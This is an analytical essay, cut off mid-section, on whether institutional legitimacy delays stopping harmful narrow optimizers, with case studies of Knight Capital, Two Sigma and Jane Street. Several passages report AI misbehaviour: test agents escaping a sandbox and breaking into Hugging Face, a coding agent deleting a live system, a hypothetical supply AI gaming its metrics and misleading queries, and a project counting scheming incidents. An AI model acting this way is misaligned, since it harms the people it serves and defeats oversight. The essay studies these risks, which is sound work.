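# How Institutional Legitimacy Shields Narrow Optimizers from Being Stopped

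## The claim and the terms it needs

Many established organizations run automated systems that optimize a single number. Trading firms use them to make profits, platforms to hold users' attention, government departments to find debts, and armed forces to process targets. Some of these systems have kept running after people saw them do harm. One explanation is that people hesitate to stop what a licensed firm, a ministry or an army does as part of its normal work, even when they would stop a stranger from doing the same thing.

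Two examples show the difference. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing, or needing to know, whose agents they were, as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The other example is a hypothetical from *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped from human control. A defense ministry puts a system in charge of military supplies. The system raises its efficiency figures by rerouting stock, begins to buy things its commanders never intended, and answers queries with explanations that satisfy whoever asked. The ministry itself granted the access, so nobody has broken in. For six months the output looks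 like logistics, and the damage is discovered only when forward positions run short in combat.

### One number, and what it leaves out

The supply system is a narrow optimizer, which is a system, with or without machine learning, that pushes one measurable quantity up or down and ignores what the measure leaves out. The quantity is a proxy measure, meaning that it stands in for what people want, as clicks on a website may stand in for satisfaction. Some narrow optimizers are also agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little human supervision. Others are a few lines of arithmetic in an accounting program.

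Suppose a call center installs software that sets a time limit for each call, and its managers configure the software to raise the number of calls each operator closes per hour.

| Time limit per call | Calls closed per hour | Problems solved per hour | Callers left without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 2 | 18 |

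As the time per call drops from fifteen minutes to ten, closed calls and solved problems both rise, so a manager who checked the proxy over that range would have had good reason to trust it. From ten minutes to five, closed calls double, but solved problems fall from five to four. The software still cuts the time to three minutes, because that closes twenty calls instead of twelve. Some of the eighteen disappointed callers then call back, and their second calls count as new ones to close.

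Let *m(a)* be the score that an action *a* earns on the measure, and *v(a)* the value people hoped to get from it. The system picks the *a* that makes *m(a)* largest. That action may not make *v(a)* largest, even if *m* and *v* were correlated over past, moderate choices. The call-center software does exactly what the managers asked, so an engineer looking for a bug would find none.

### What a stop needs

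A stop is any act that halts a system while it is running, whether by a switch or by its owner, a supplier, an agency or a court. A later fine or apology does not count. Perez argues that stopping a system depends on rules about who may act and on what grounds, as well as on equipment, though the usual talk of "kill switches" suggests only the equipment. In his analysis, a stop needs a way to halt the system (the means), someone entitled to use it (authority), evidence that counts as sufficient (a trigger), and people whose knowledge others will heed (standing). He calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.

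His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The button is the means, anyone present has the authority to press it, and the trigger is a visible hazard, such as a man caught in the steps, that nobody needs expert standing to recognize. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but none pressed the button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

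Probably no one left that escalator running out of respect for the transit authority. Perez cites a similar pattern among airline pilots, who break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches although the rules require it. People fail to stop things for reasons unrelated to an institution's standing, so the fact that a harmful system kept running is, on its own, poor evidence that legitimacy protected it.

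Standing is the least obvious of the four requirements, and chemical plants show why it matters. U.S. federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators." The worker who first notices the danger has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Perez finds that all four requirements are less well met with agentic AI. The developer, the company using the system and the company supplying the computers can each halt part of it, but none can halt all of it. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

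### Why accepted organizations face fewer questions

Institutional legitimacy here follows the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995): "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. Suchman distinguished three grounds for it. An audience may accept an organization because it serves the audience's interests (pragmatic legitimacy), because the audience approves of what it does (moral), or because people understand it so readily that they take it for granted (cognitive). People can accept an organization as legitimate without liking it, as most do with the tax office.

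The third ground matters most for the question of stopping. *Organizational Legitimacy*, a later handbook chapter by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), including Suchman, separates organizations that people have recently examined and found "proper" from those that are merely "accepted," which nobody has examined lately. Deephouse and colleagues hold that the accepted organizations are more secure, because an inspector who passes a food company this year can fail it next year, whereas a shopper who has never wondered about the company has no verdict to revise. They say organizations go unexamined mostly because examining them takes effort. A shopper cannot investigate the maker of every item in the basket, and a state lacks the staff to assess every organization in its territory. They add in a note that regulators may give some prominent and reputable organizations only token scrutiny.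 That is very close to the claim about narrow optimizers, but they offer it as a possibility, without evidence.

They call an organization "debated" when it loses acceptance and falls into open dispute, such as a food company after a listeria outbreak. Debated organizations have less freedom and are monitored more closely. So if legitimacy protects harmful systems, the protection should weaken once a scandal breaks.

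*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of why acceptance reduces inspection, beyond saving effort. Organizations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that their society regards as marks of a well-run organization, such as a safety office or a staff of economists. Having them gives the organization an account of itself that protects it "from having its conduct questioned." But general rules fit daily work badly. A required treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and an organization that checked closely whether its work matched its rules would mostly produce a public record of the mismatch.

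Organizations get around this problem by decoupling, which means keeping formal rules and controls for show while the actual work proceeds separately. They keep their goals vague and data on results out of sight. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. A shared confidence that everybody is acting in good faith holds such an organization together. Inspecting people threatens that confidence because it suggests that they might not be acting in good faith. So managers avoid inspection, as do outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies, which take credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan insist that this good faith is not fraudulent and may even be the best way to get people to do good work.

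Meyer and Rowan's argument is weaker where output is easy to judge, because customers and governments do inspect it and legitimacy protects an organization less. A car is much easier to test and discredit than a high-school graduate. Narrow optimizers fit this picture awkwardly, because an organization that runs one usually has a precise output figure that it updates daily and checks constantly. Whatever goes uninspected must be something that figure doesn't measure. A good figure may even make matters worse by giving managers and overseers solid evidence to cite, though this is an inference from Meyer and Rowan's argument, not a claim they made.

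Their article is theoretical. It sets out six propositions, illustrates them, and suggests how others might test them, which some later work did. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which endorsements and ties to other organizations raised the survival rate of non-profits in Toronto, and in which legitimacy made American hospitals less likely to close. Those studies measured whether organizations survived, but did not measure whether a harmful system inside a surviving organization ran for longer than it should have.

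### Challenger and the moving standard

Insiders who have the data sometimes let a danger continue, and deference from outsiders cannot explain why. The best-known account of this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers could examine the rings only after a shuttle returned, and they had found damage after earlier flights. Each time, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, adding a heat-resistant putty as extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had allowed, so the standard fell a long way without anyone deciding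 to lower it. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers that a launch would be unsafe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to treat departures from its own safety rules as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had made a disastrous mistake but were not guilty of misconduct. She saw the same pattern before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Vaughan reports that a few days after that accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had struck the shuttle and explained, "We were comfortable with it." Her theory explains how insiders stop seeing a danger that would be obvious to an outsider, while Meyer and Rowan's explains why outsiders don't inspect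 the organization. On the night before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, while those who wanted to fly did not have to prove that it was safe. NASA's shuttle program was not a narrow optimizer, but this burden of proof recurs with such systems.

### The claim, and how it could fail

The claim can be stated so that evidence could disprove it. A narrow optimizer does harm that its measure does not count. Someone who knows of the harm has the means and authority to stop the system, but no one does, because the system belongs to an organization people accept as legitimate.

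The last part asserts a cause. It implies that the same system, doing the same harm on the same evidence, would have been stopped sooner if an organization without that standing had run it. The claim fails for a particular case if nobody knew, if nobody could have acted, or if the people who could have acted would have let an organization without that standing keep running the system too. It fails in general if accepted organizations halt their harmful systems as quickly as others do, or more quickly. This is plausible, because a licensed firm has a known address, records that an inspector can demand, and a license to lose, while an anonymous operator abroad has none of these. Legitimacy may make an organization easier to stop while also making people slower to order it to stop.

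If legitimacy protects such systems, it could do so in four ways. The simplest is trust, where no one looks for harm because no one suspects it. Deephouse and colleagues call this acceptance, and it should end as soon as credible evidence reaches someone with the power to act. If a system keeps running for months afterward, something other than trust must be protecting it.

The second is permission. An authority has licensed the activity, and people assume the license covers whatever the system does while carrying it out. A permit to trade implies little about a particular trading strategy, but an official who sees a licensed trader trading may see no reason to act. Bollinger and colleagues describe this difficulty for AI systems inside institutions, where everyone knows which system is acting and that its access is legitimate, but people fail to recognize that its conduct has become a problem.

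Legitimacy may also place the burden of proof on critics. On this route, people know of the alleged harm, but the system runs until critics prove it. An interim order can reverse this. It is a temporary order by a regulator or court that takes effect before the facts are finally decided, so the system waits while the argument goes on. Well-regarded companies do not always get the benefit of the doubt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone while disputing the grounds, as Perez relates.

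Dependence can also protect a system by making it too hard to stop. Institutions reshape their work around the system's output until overriding it would disrupt everything else, a process that Bollinger and colleagues call entrenchment. Of the four, dependence is the weakest support for the claim, because people can depend on an organization they despise, such as a monopoly water company, and legitimacy doesn't explain that dependence. Dependence supports the claim only where people let the system become indispensable because they regarded its owner as sound.

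Against all four stand explanations that do without legitimacy.

- **Disputed harm.** Competent people looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether the system was doing damage, or how much.
- **Real benefits.** The system did enough good that a reasonable person might have kept it running in spite of the harm.
- **No technical means.** Nobody had a way to halt it, or to halt it in time.
- **No legal power.** Somebody could have halted it in practice, but no one had clear authority to do so.

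Two of these explanations are easy to confuse with the routes. Disputed harm looks like the burden of proof, because in both a critic has failed to convince. The case belongs to the burden of proof only if the same evidence would have been enough against an organization with no standing. A lack of legal power resembles permission, because a license can remove an official's power to intervene as well as the wish to. The case supports the claim if an official had the power but didn't use it because the activity was licensed. If the official lacked the power, the law explains the outcome, even if the organization's reputation influenced that law. Real cases will seldom be this clear, and several explanations may hold at once.

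### The same idea in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have made related arguments for some years, usually about systems more capable than any in the case histories. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes societies much better at achieving what they can measure but helps less with what they cannot. Companies would pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and police forces would reduce reported crime as a stand-in for safety. At first the improvements would be real. Later they would come increasingly from manipulating customers and concealing failures, and by then thoughtful people would disagree about whether things were going well. In his account, the harm comes through ordinary institutions doing recognizable work. But it goes uncorrected largely because people are confused about whether it is occurring,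 so the example belongs under disputed harm as much as under trust.

In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, shifted attention from single systems to competition. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and firms share power and none is in charge. In his main scenario, companies automate their management one after another because those that hold back lose business, and together they keep production going at the expense of the people it was meant to serve. He stressed that removing any one participant would not stop this process, because a competitor would take its place. If Critch is right, an official who overcame all deference and shut down one respectable firm would change very little, so his account competes with the legitimacy claim as an explanation of why the process is hard to stop.

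*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) presents the version of the argument in which change happens most slowly. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need weakens as AI takes over those roles. As Bollinger and colleagues summarize the conclusion, small improvements in AI could erode human influence until people had lost it, even if no system sought power in a coordinated way. Legitimacy is mostly in the background of this account, in that institutions remain familiar while they depend less and less on people.

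The closest match is "Institutional Compromise," the 2026 threat model from which the defense-ministry example comes. Bollinger and colleagues define it as an AI agent gaining access to powerful institutional systems, for economic or political reasons, and then exploiting or mishandling that access. They contrast it with an agent that escapes its developer and has to acquire its own computers and money, which may leave traces. An agent inside an institution already has what it needs, the institution is both operator and victim, and there may never be a single incident to investigate. They judge that today's AI systems already have the capabilities that institutional compromise requires.

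Bollinger and colleagues offer only weak evidence for that judgment. They point to a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that, in December 2025, was given a routine bug fix, chose to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a thirteen-hour outage. The episode shows an authorized agent going far beyond its task, but an outage like that is highly conspicuous, so it is a poor example of drift that nobody notices. They also cite a monitoring project that found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behavior, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards, among more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts. Those transcripts show how AI systems behaved toward their users, but contain no evidence about whether a ministry or a bank would have been slow to intervene. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory and say that no one has validated them against real incidents.

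All four writings argue about what could happen, and the later ones don't confirm the earlier ones by agreeing with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that evidence for one step in such a chain of reasoning does not automatically support the whole pathway, which applies to all four. Showing that a proxy measure can diverge from what people want, as the call center example does, doesn't establish whether anyone will notice or whether those who notice will defer. Only a record of what particular people knew, when they knew it, and what they could have done about it is evidence about that last step.

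## Knight Capital and Two Sigma: faults inside licensed trading firms

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. The fault lasted about 45 minutes, although people inside and outside the firm noticed it within the first few minutes. At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, staff reported a weakness in the controls over its trading models, and the firm took four years to deal with it. Both were established firms that regulators had allowed into the markets. Knight's case challenges the claim that legitimacy protects harmful systems, because the firm was the main victim and had a strong reason to stop the fault.

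### How Knight's router lost count

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A router called SMARS alone accounted for at least one percent of all such trading. SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and turned each into one or more "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues.

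A router that works this way must stop sending child orders once they have filled the parent order. An old SMARS function called Power Peg did this by keeping a running count of the shares filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterward. The move had disconnected Power Peg from its count, so if anything activated it again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

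For seven years nothing did. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced a program for small investors' orders, to begin on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. To switch on the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server that held the old code also received the new code.

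SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which rapidly sent out child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass that information to SMARS.

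SMARS generated more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it held in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

SMARS fits the definition of a narrow optimizer only loosely. It filled orders without regard to anything else, but nobody had given it a bad target. Unlike the call-center software, it had a bug. The Knight case is therefore little help in understanding how a proxy measure can diverge from what people want. It is more useful for studying how people decided what to do while a licensed firm's system was causing obvious damage.

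### Who could have stopped it

The first warning came an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had also received some orders for early trading, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent automated emails in response that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." By 9:30 it had sent 97 of these to a group of Knight staff. A recipient who knew that Power Peg was supposed to be gone could have worked out that the installation had gone wrong. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. In Perez's terms there was no trigger, because nobody at Knight had decided that such a message was a reason to act. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

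At 9:30 senior staff could see large positions building up in Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to any unfilled customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but nothing enforced it automatically. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, was not connected to order entry. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic block at $2 million would have been triggered almost at once.

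Knight knew how to build such a block. The SEC noted that the firm had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, triggered when losses or gains passed a set limit. It had nothing similar for SMARS, perhaps because people thought of a router as a way to pass orders along rather than as a source of risk. A separate control kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened for the exchange's opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

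Knight's technologists had to fix the problem, and they looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. They made it worse when they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Removing recently installed software is a common response to a fault that appears on its first day of use, but incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

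A broker can disconnect a router before anyone understands what is wrong with it, so Knight's technology staff did not need to find the cause before acting. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They had none, and the firm had no supervisory procedures for serious incidents of any sort.

This baffled other traders. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, reported that executives at such firms typically have a simple command that halts trading immediately. David Lauer, who had recently left a high-speed trading firm, told them that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Knight's employees were asking where the off switch was, and the company had not told them. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned,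 but this does not rule out that the firm had a switch nobody felt entitled to use.

Some NYSE officials and Knight employees sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers soon after the opening, and the exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said it had contacted the firm "within minutes." By the third minute, trading across all stocks on the exchange was more than double its average for the previous week. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. According to unnamed sources in a press report excerpted on the technology forum Slashdot, NYSE floor officials called Knight at about 9:35, found that its traders and supervisors could not locate the problem, and called several more times before deciding "to shut the firm off."

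According to the SEC's order, Knight itself stopped the orders. Both accounts could be true, since Knight was sending orders to several venues and the NYSE may have cut off only the orders sent to it. If the unnamed sources were right, the NYSE was able to halt Knight's trading there but spent some time on the telephone before doing so. That delay is the part of the Knight story that most resembles deference to an established firm.

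### Whether Knight's standing bought it time

The exchange may have phoned Knight because it lacked the information to judge the trades itself, rather than out of respect for the firm. It received child orders from a registered broker, and each looked like any other order. It could not see the 212 parent orders inside Knight's system, so it could not know that Knight had already filled them. Knight handled a tenth of the country's share trading, so it might have had an unusually large client that morning. The officials knew that prices were behaving strangely and that Knight was involved, but only Knight could say whether it meant to make those trades.

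This is close to the permission route, but the officials called Knight, so they did not assume that all was well. To show that Knight's standing delayed them, we would need to know how the exchange treated a small, little-known broker whose orders went wrong in the same way. A trader with no standing would not be a useful comparison, because automated trading typically reaches an exchange through a registered broker. Knight's position also helped the exchange, because its officials knew whom to call. If Knight had been ready to disconnect its router, a single call at 9:35 could have ended the episode.

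Some outside controls worked without anyone having to judge Knight. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, reports that Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, called the event unacceptable but said that recently adopted circuit breakers, which had halted trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, had helped to limit its impact. Such halts depend on the price of the stock, whoever is trading it. Even so, in 37 stocks the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

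The exchange did not rescue Knight afterward either. According to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, it identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One of the affected stocks, a tiny company called Wizzard Software, had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. The rest of Knight's trades stood. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that the firm attributed a quarterly loss of $764.3 million to the episode, including a $143 million charge for its weaker brand and competitive position. The following July, its parent company combined with another trading company, GETCO. The SEC found that some other investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades, while others got better ones.

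So the people best placed to stop SMARS were watching their own firm lose money, and they had no reason to tolerate it. Unread emails, an unconnected monitor and the lack of any rule about disconnecting are enough to explain why it ran for 45 minutes. None of the accounts reports that staff hesitated to halt the router because it would let customers down, which would have been a form of dependence, and Knight did send clients to its rivals to complete their orders.

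Knight's reputation did matter that Friday, when TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, two large brokerages, resumed sending it their clients' orders. TD Ameritrade's chief executive called Knight "a good and trusted partner." E*Trade had not yet resumed. Emergency financing kept the firm open over the same period. This agrees with the research that Deephouse and colleagues cite on legitimacy and survival, but by then the faulty trading had been over for two days.

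The preceding year supports the claim better. Since July 2011, a federal rule on brokers' access to markets had required Knight to have controls against erroneous orders, and the SEC found that Knight had never met the requirement. Knight's compliance department did assess the controls, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to record that controls existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certificate that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, although he was supposed to certify that its controls did comply.

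This looks much like decoupling, since Knight's controls were orderly on paper but nobody had examined the router. However, the element of show is missing. The SEC accepted that the wording of the certificate was a drafting error, and that the chief executive and the eight senior employees who reported to him all believed Knight was in compliance. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling allows for such sincere belief.

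Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, after a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that system worked and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. This resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, but it was not normalization of deviance, because nobody at Knight knowingly accepted the defect in SMARS.

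The SEC's account describes no outsider who saw these gaps and let them pass because Knight was a large and respected broker. Such a case would have given the claim real support. The reviews it describes were Knight's own, and the reviewers thought they had done what the rule required. Trust in Knight may be why no outsider looked more closely, but a shortage of examiners would produce the same result.

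The SEC may also have made Knight's controls look worse than they would have seemed at the time. When it announced the case, it identified two critical missteps, the 2005 code change and the botched 2012 installation. The finance professor J. R. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considered the installation perhaps the least serious of Knight's failures. He thought the worst was leaving Power Peg untested in 2005, and both that and the 2003 decision to keep the code came before the rule existed. In his view, the SEC may have found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million because a technician failed to copy a file to one of eight servers, and so compiled a long list of other failings, many of which don't stand up. He singled out the complaint that SMARS lacked adequate controls of its own. He argued that code that only other code can call doesn't normally repeat earlier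 checks, just as a program doesn't ask for the customer's password again in every routine.

Varma's analogy works for checks on what enters a router, but the SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. With 212 orders entering and millions leaving, even a crude comparison would have been enough to reveal the fault. Varma also concentrates on how the fault arose, whereas the question here is why it ran for 45 minutes. He is right, though, that an investigator who starts from a disaster will find failings that few people would have remarked on a month earlier.

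### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma, which John Overdeck and David Siegel founded in 2001, invests other people's money. Its researchers, known as quants, build computer models that forecast the prices of stocks and other assets, and the firm trades on the forecasts. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the weight it gives to a particular kind of data. Two Sigma approved models before releasing them, but it kept some models' parameters in a database that many employees could access, so an employee could change an approved model without anyone approving the change.

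ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) describes the settlement with Two Sigma over this weakness, which the SEC announced in January 2025. Employees had warned that numerous colleagues had unfettered access to the database, but the firm waited four years to address the problem. The changes that exposed it continued until August 2023, so the first warnings date from about 2019. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

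Jian Wu, who joined Two Sigma in 2018 and rose to senior vice president, is accused of exploiting the weakness. The SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought cases against him on September 11, 2025. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that he told the firm they produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform in use. When the firm found out, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

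A copied forecast can hurt a fund's clients by distorting how much the fund trades. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of three models and buys a stock in proportion to the result. The first model predicts a rise of 2 percent, the second no change and the third a fall of 1 percent, so the average is a rise of about 0.33 percent. If someone alters the third model to copy the first, the average becomes about 1.33 percent. The fund now buys four times as much of the stock, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Two Sigma's method of combining forecasts is surely more elaborate, but the SEC alleges a similar effect, in which the firm traded for clients in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

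The copy also makes its author look good, because the third model now has as strong a record as the first. Here, the apparent performance of a researcher's models was a proxy for what they added to the firm's knowledge, and according to prosecutors, Wu raised that apparent performance without adding to the knowledge. By his own figures, his pay was $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. It rose to about $23 million for 2022.

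West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the unintended trades gained about $450 million for some funds, including funds in which Two Sigma's employees invested, and lost $170 million for other clients. That is a net gain of about $280 million for the firm's investors as a whole. A manager who followed only the total would have seen a successful year and had no cause for alarm, and the clients who lost money could not examine the models' parameters.

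The first public sign came in January 2023, when an anonymous user of the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu posted a boastful chart of a quant's earnings that ended at $23.5 million. The post spread widely, and people in the industry guessed that its author worked at Two Sigma. West Side Spirit treats the post as the start of Wu's downfall. Two Sigma suspended him that August and told investors about the losses in October.

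In a December 2023 court filing, however, Wu blamed any losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. He was asking the court to make the firm name the employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation, and he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. The SEC's case against the firm supports his claim about weak controls, but does not establish that unapproved changes were common. If they were, Two Sigma's approval process had become something of a formality, and the normalization of deviance would describe the firm better than one employee's dishonesty.

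No court has tested either version. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The government is also trying to seize his Manhattan apartment. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an arrest, a plea or a trial.

### A failure of minutes and a failure of years

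| | Knight Capital | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Automated emails, 89 minutes before the market opened | Reports from staff, about 2019 |
| How long the harm lasted | About 45 minutes | About 21 months, as alleged |
| Who saw the harm while it was happening | Senior staff, other employees and the NYSE | No one but Wu, on the prosecutors' account |
| Who lost most | The firm | Clients, whom the firm repaid |
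| What was missing | A rule for disconnecting the router, and automatic limits | Control over who could change approved models |
| Penalty on the firm | $12 million | $90 million |

After 9:30, Knight's staff knew that something was wrong, but the firm had not settled who should disconnect the router or when. Two Sigma's managers, by contrast, clearly had the authority to restrict access to the database and could have done so at any time in four years. But the staff who complained could report only a weakness. No one has alleged any harm during at least the first two years, and when the harm began, the staff who had given the warning did not know about it.

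Two Sigma therefore had little opportunity to stop its models. Halting them in 2019 would have been an odd response to an insecure database, and after November 2021 nobody with the power to halt them seems to have known that they were damaging clients. But the firm did know that the database was a risk, and it delayed securing it. The delay suggests that the burden of proof lay with the people who wanted the database secured, although the published accounts do not describe how managers answered them.

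Two Sigma also had a more mundane reason for delay. Its founders had fallen out so badly that the firm listed their feud as a material risk in a March 2023 regulatory filing. The firm cited disagreements over organization and succession, and warned that the tension was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects, a category that includes securing a database. In his own filing, Wu blamed the feud for the weak controls, which was not much of an exaggeration.

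Trust did play a part, mostly within Two Sigma. Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the charges, said that Wu's employer had "trusted him to act with integrity" in building its models. A prosecutor has reason to present a victim as trusting, but the remark fits a firm that gave highly qualified researchers free access to its parameters. Two Sigma's clients also trusted the firm with their money without being able to check its models. Their trust may have spared it awkward questions, but it didn't lead them to ignore a warning, because nobody had given them one. Once the firm had evidence of the changes, it suspended Wu, informed its investors and compensated those who had lost money, as one would expect if trust alone had been protecting the altered models.

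A closer link between the firms is that an initial permission check took the place of a check on what happened afterward. Two Sigma approved Wu's models once, and its systems kept trading with them after he had allegedly turned them into something else. Trading venues accepted Knight's orders because Knight was a registered broker, though its registration didn't show whether it meant to send them. But Two Sigma's approval was internal, and an obscure firm with the same procedures would have had the same weakness.

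Knight also provides a rough baseline for delays that legitimacy doesn't cause. Its staff could see the damage, their own firm was losing money, and they had no reason to defer to anyone, yet the trading continued for about 45 minutes. When another organization takes an hour to halt a harmful system, confusion and poor preparation are enough to explain the delay. Legitimacy is a more plausible explanation when the delay lasts months, the people in charge have evidence of harm, and others are being harmed.

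## Jane Street in India: when a profitable strategy may be manipulation

On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, barred the American trading firm Jane Street from Indian markets until it deposited 48.4 billion rupees, about half a billion dollars. SEBI alleged that the firm had pushed a share index up and down to profit from much larger bets on the same index. Jane Street denies this and says it was trading on a difference between two prices, which is legal and common. The dispute is mostly about why Jane Street traded as it did, and therefore about whether it harmed anyone, whereas at Knight Capital everyone could see that something had gone wrong.

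Jane Street was a well-established trading firm. It dates from 2000 and trades in 45 countries, and regulators in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong supervise its units. In *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025), the lawyer Vishrut Kansal called SEBI's action a "seismic blow" to a global powerhouse. The firm trades by algorithm and for profit, so it fits the definition of a narrow optimizer better than Knight's router did. Its profit does not measure whether the people on the other side of its trades are paying a price someone has distorted.

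### Index options and expiry days

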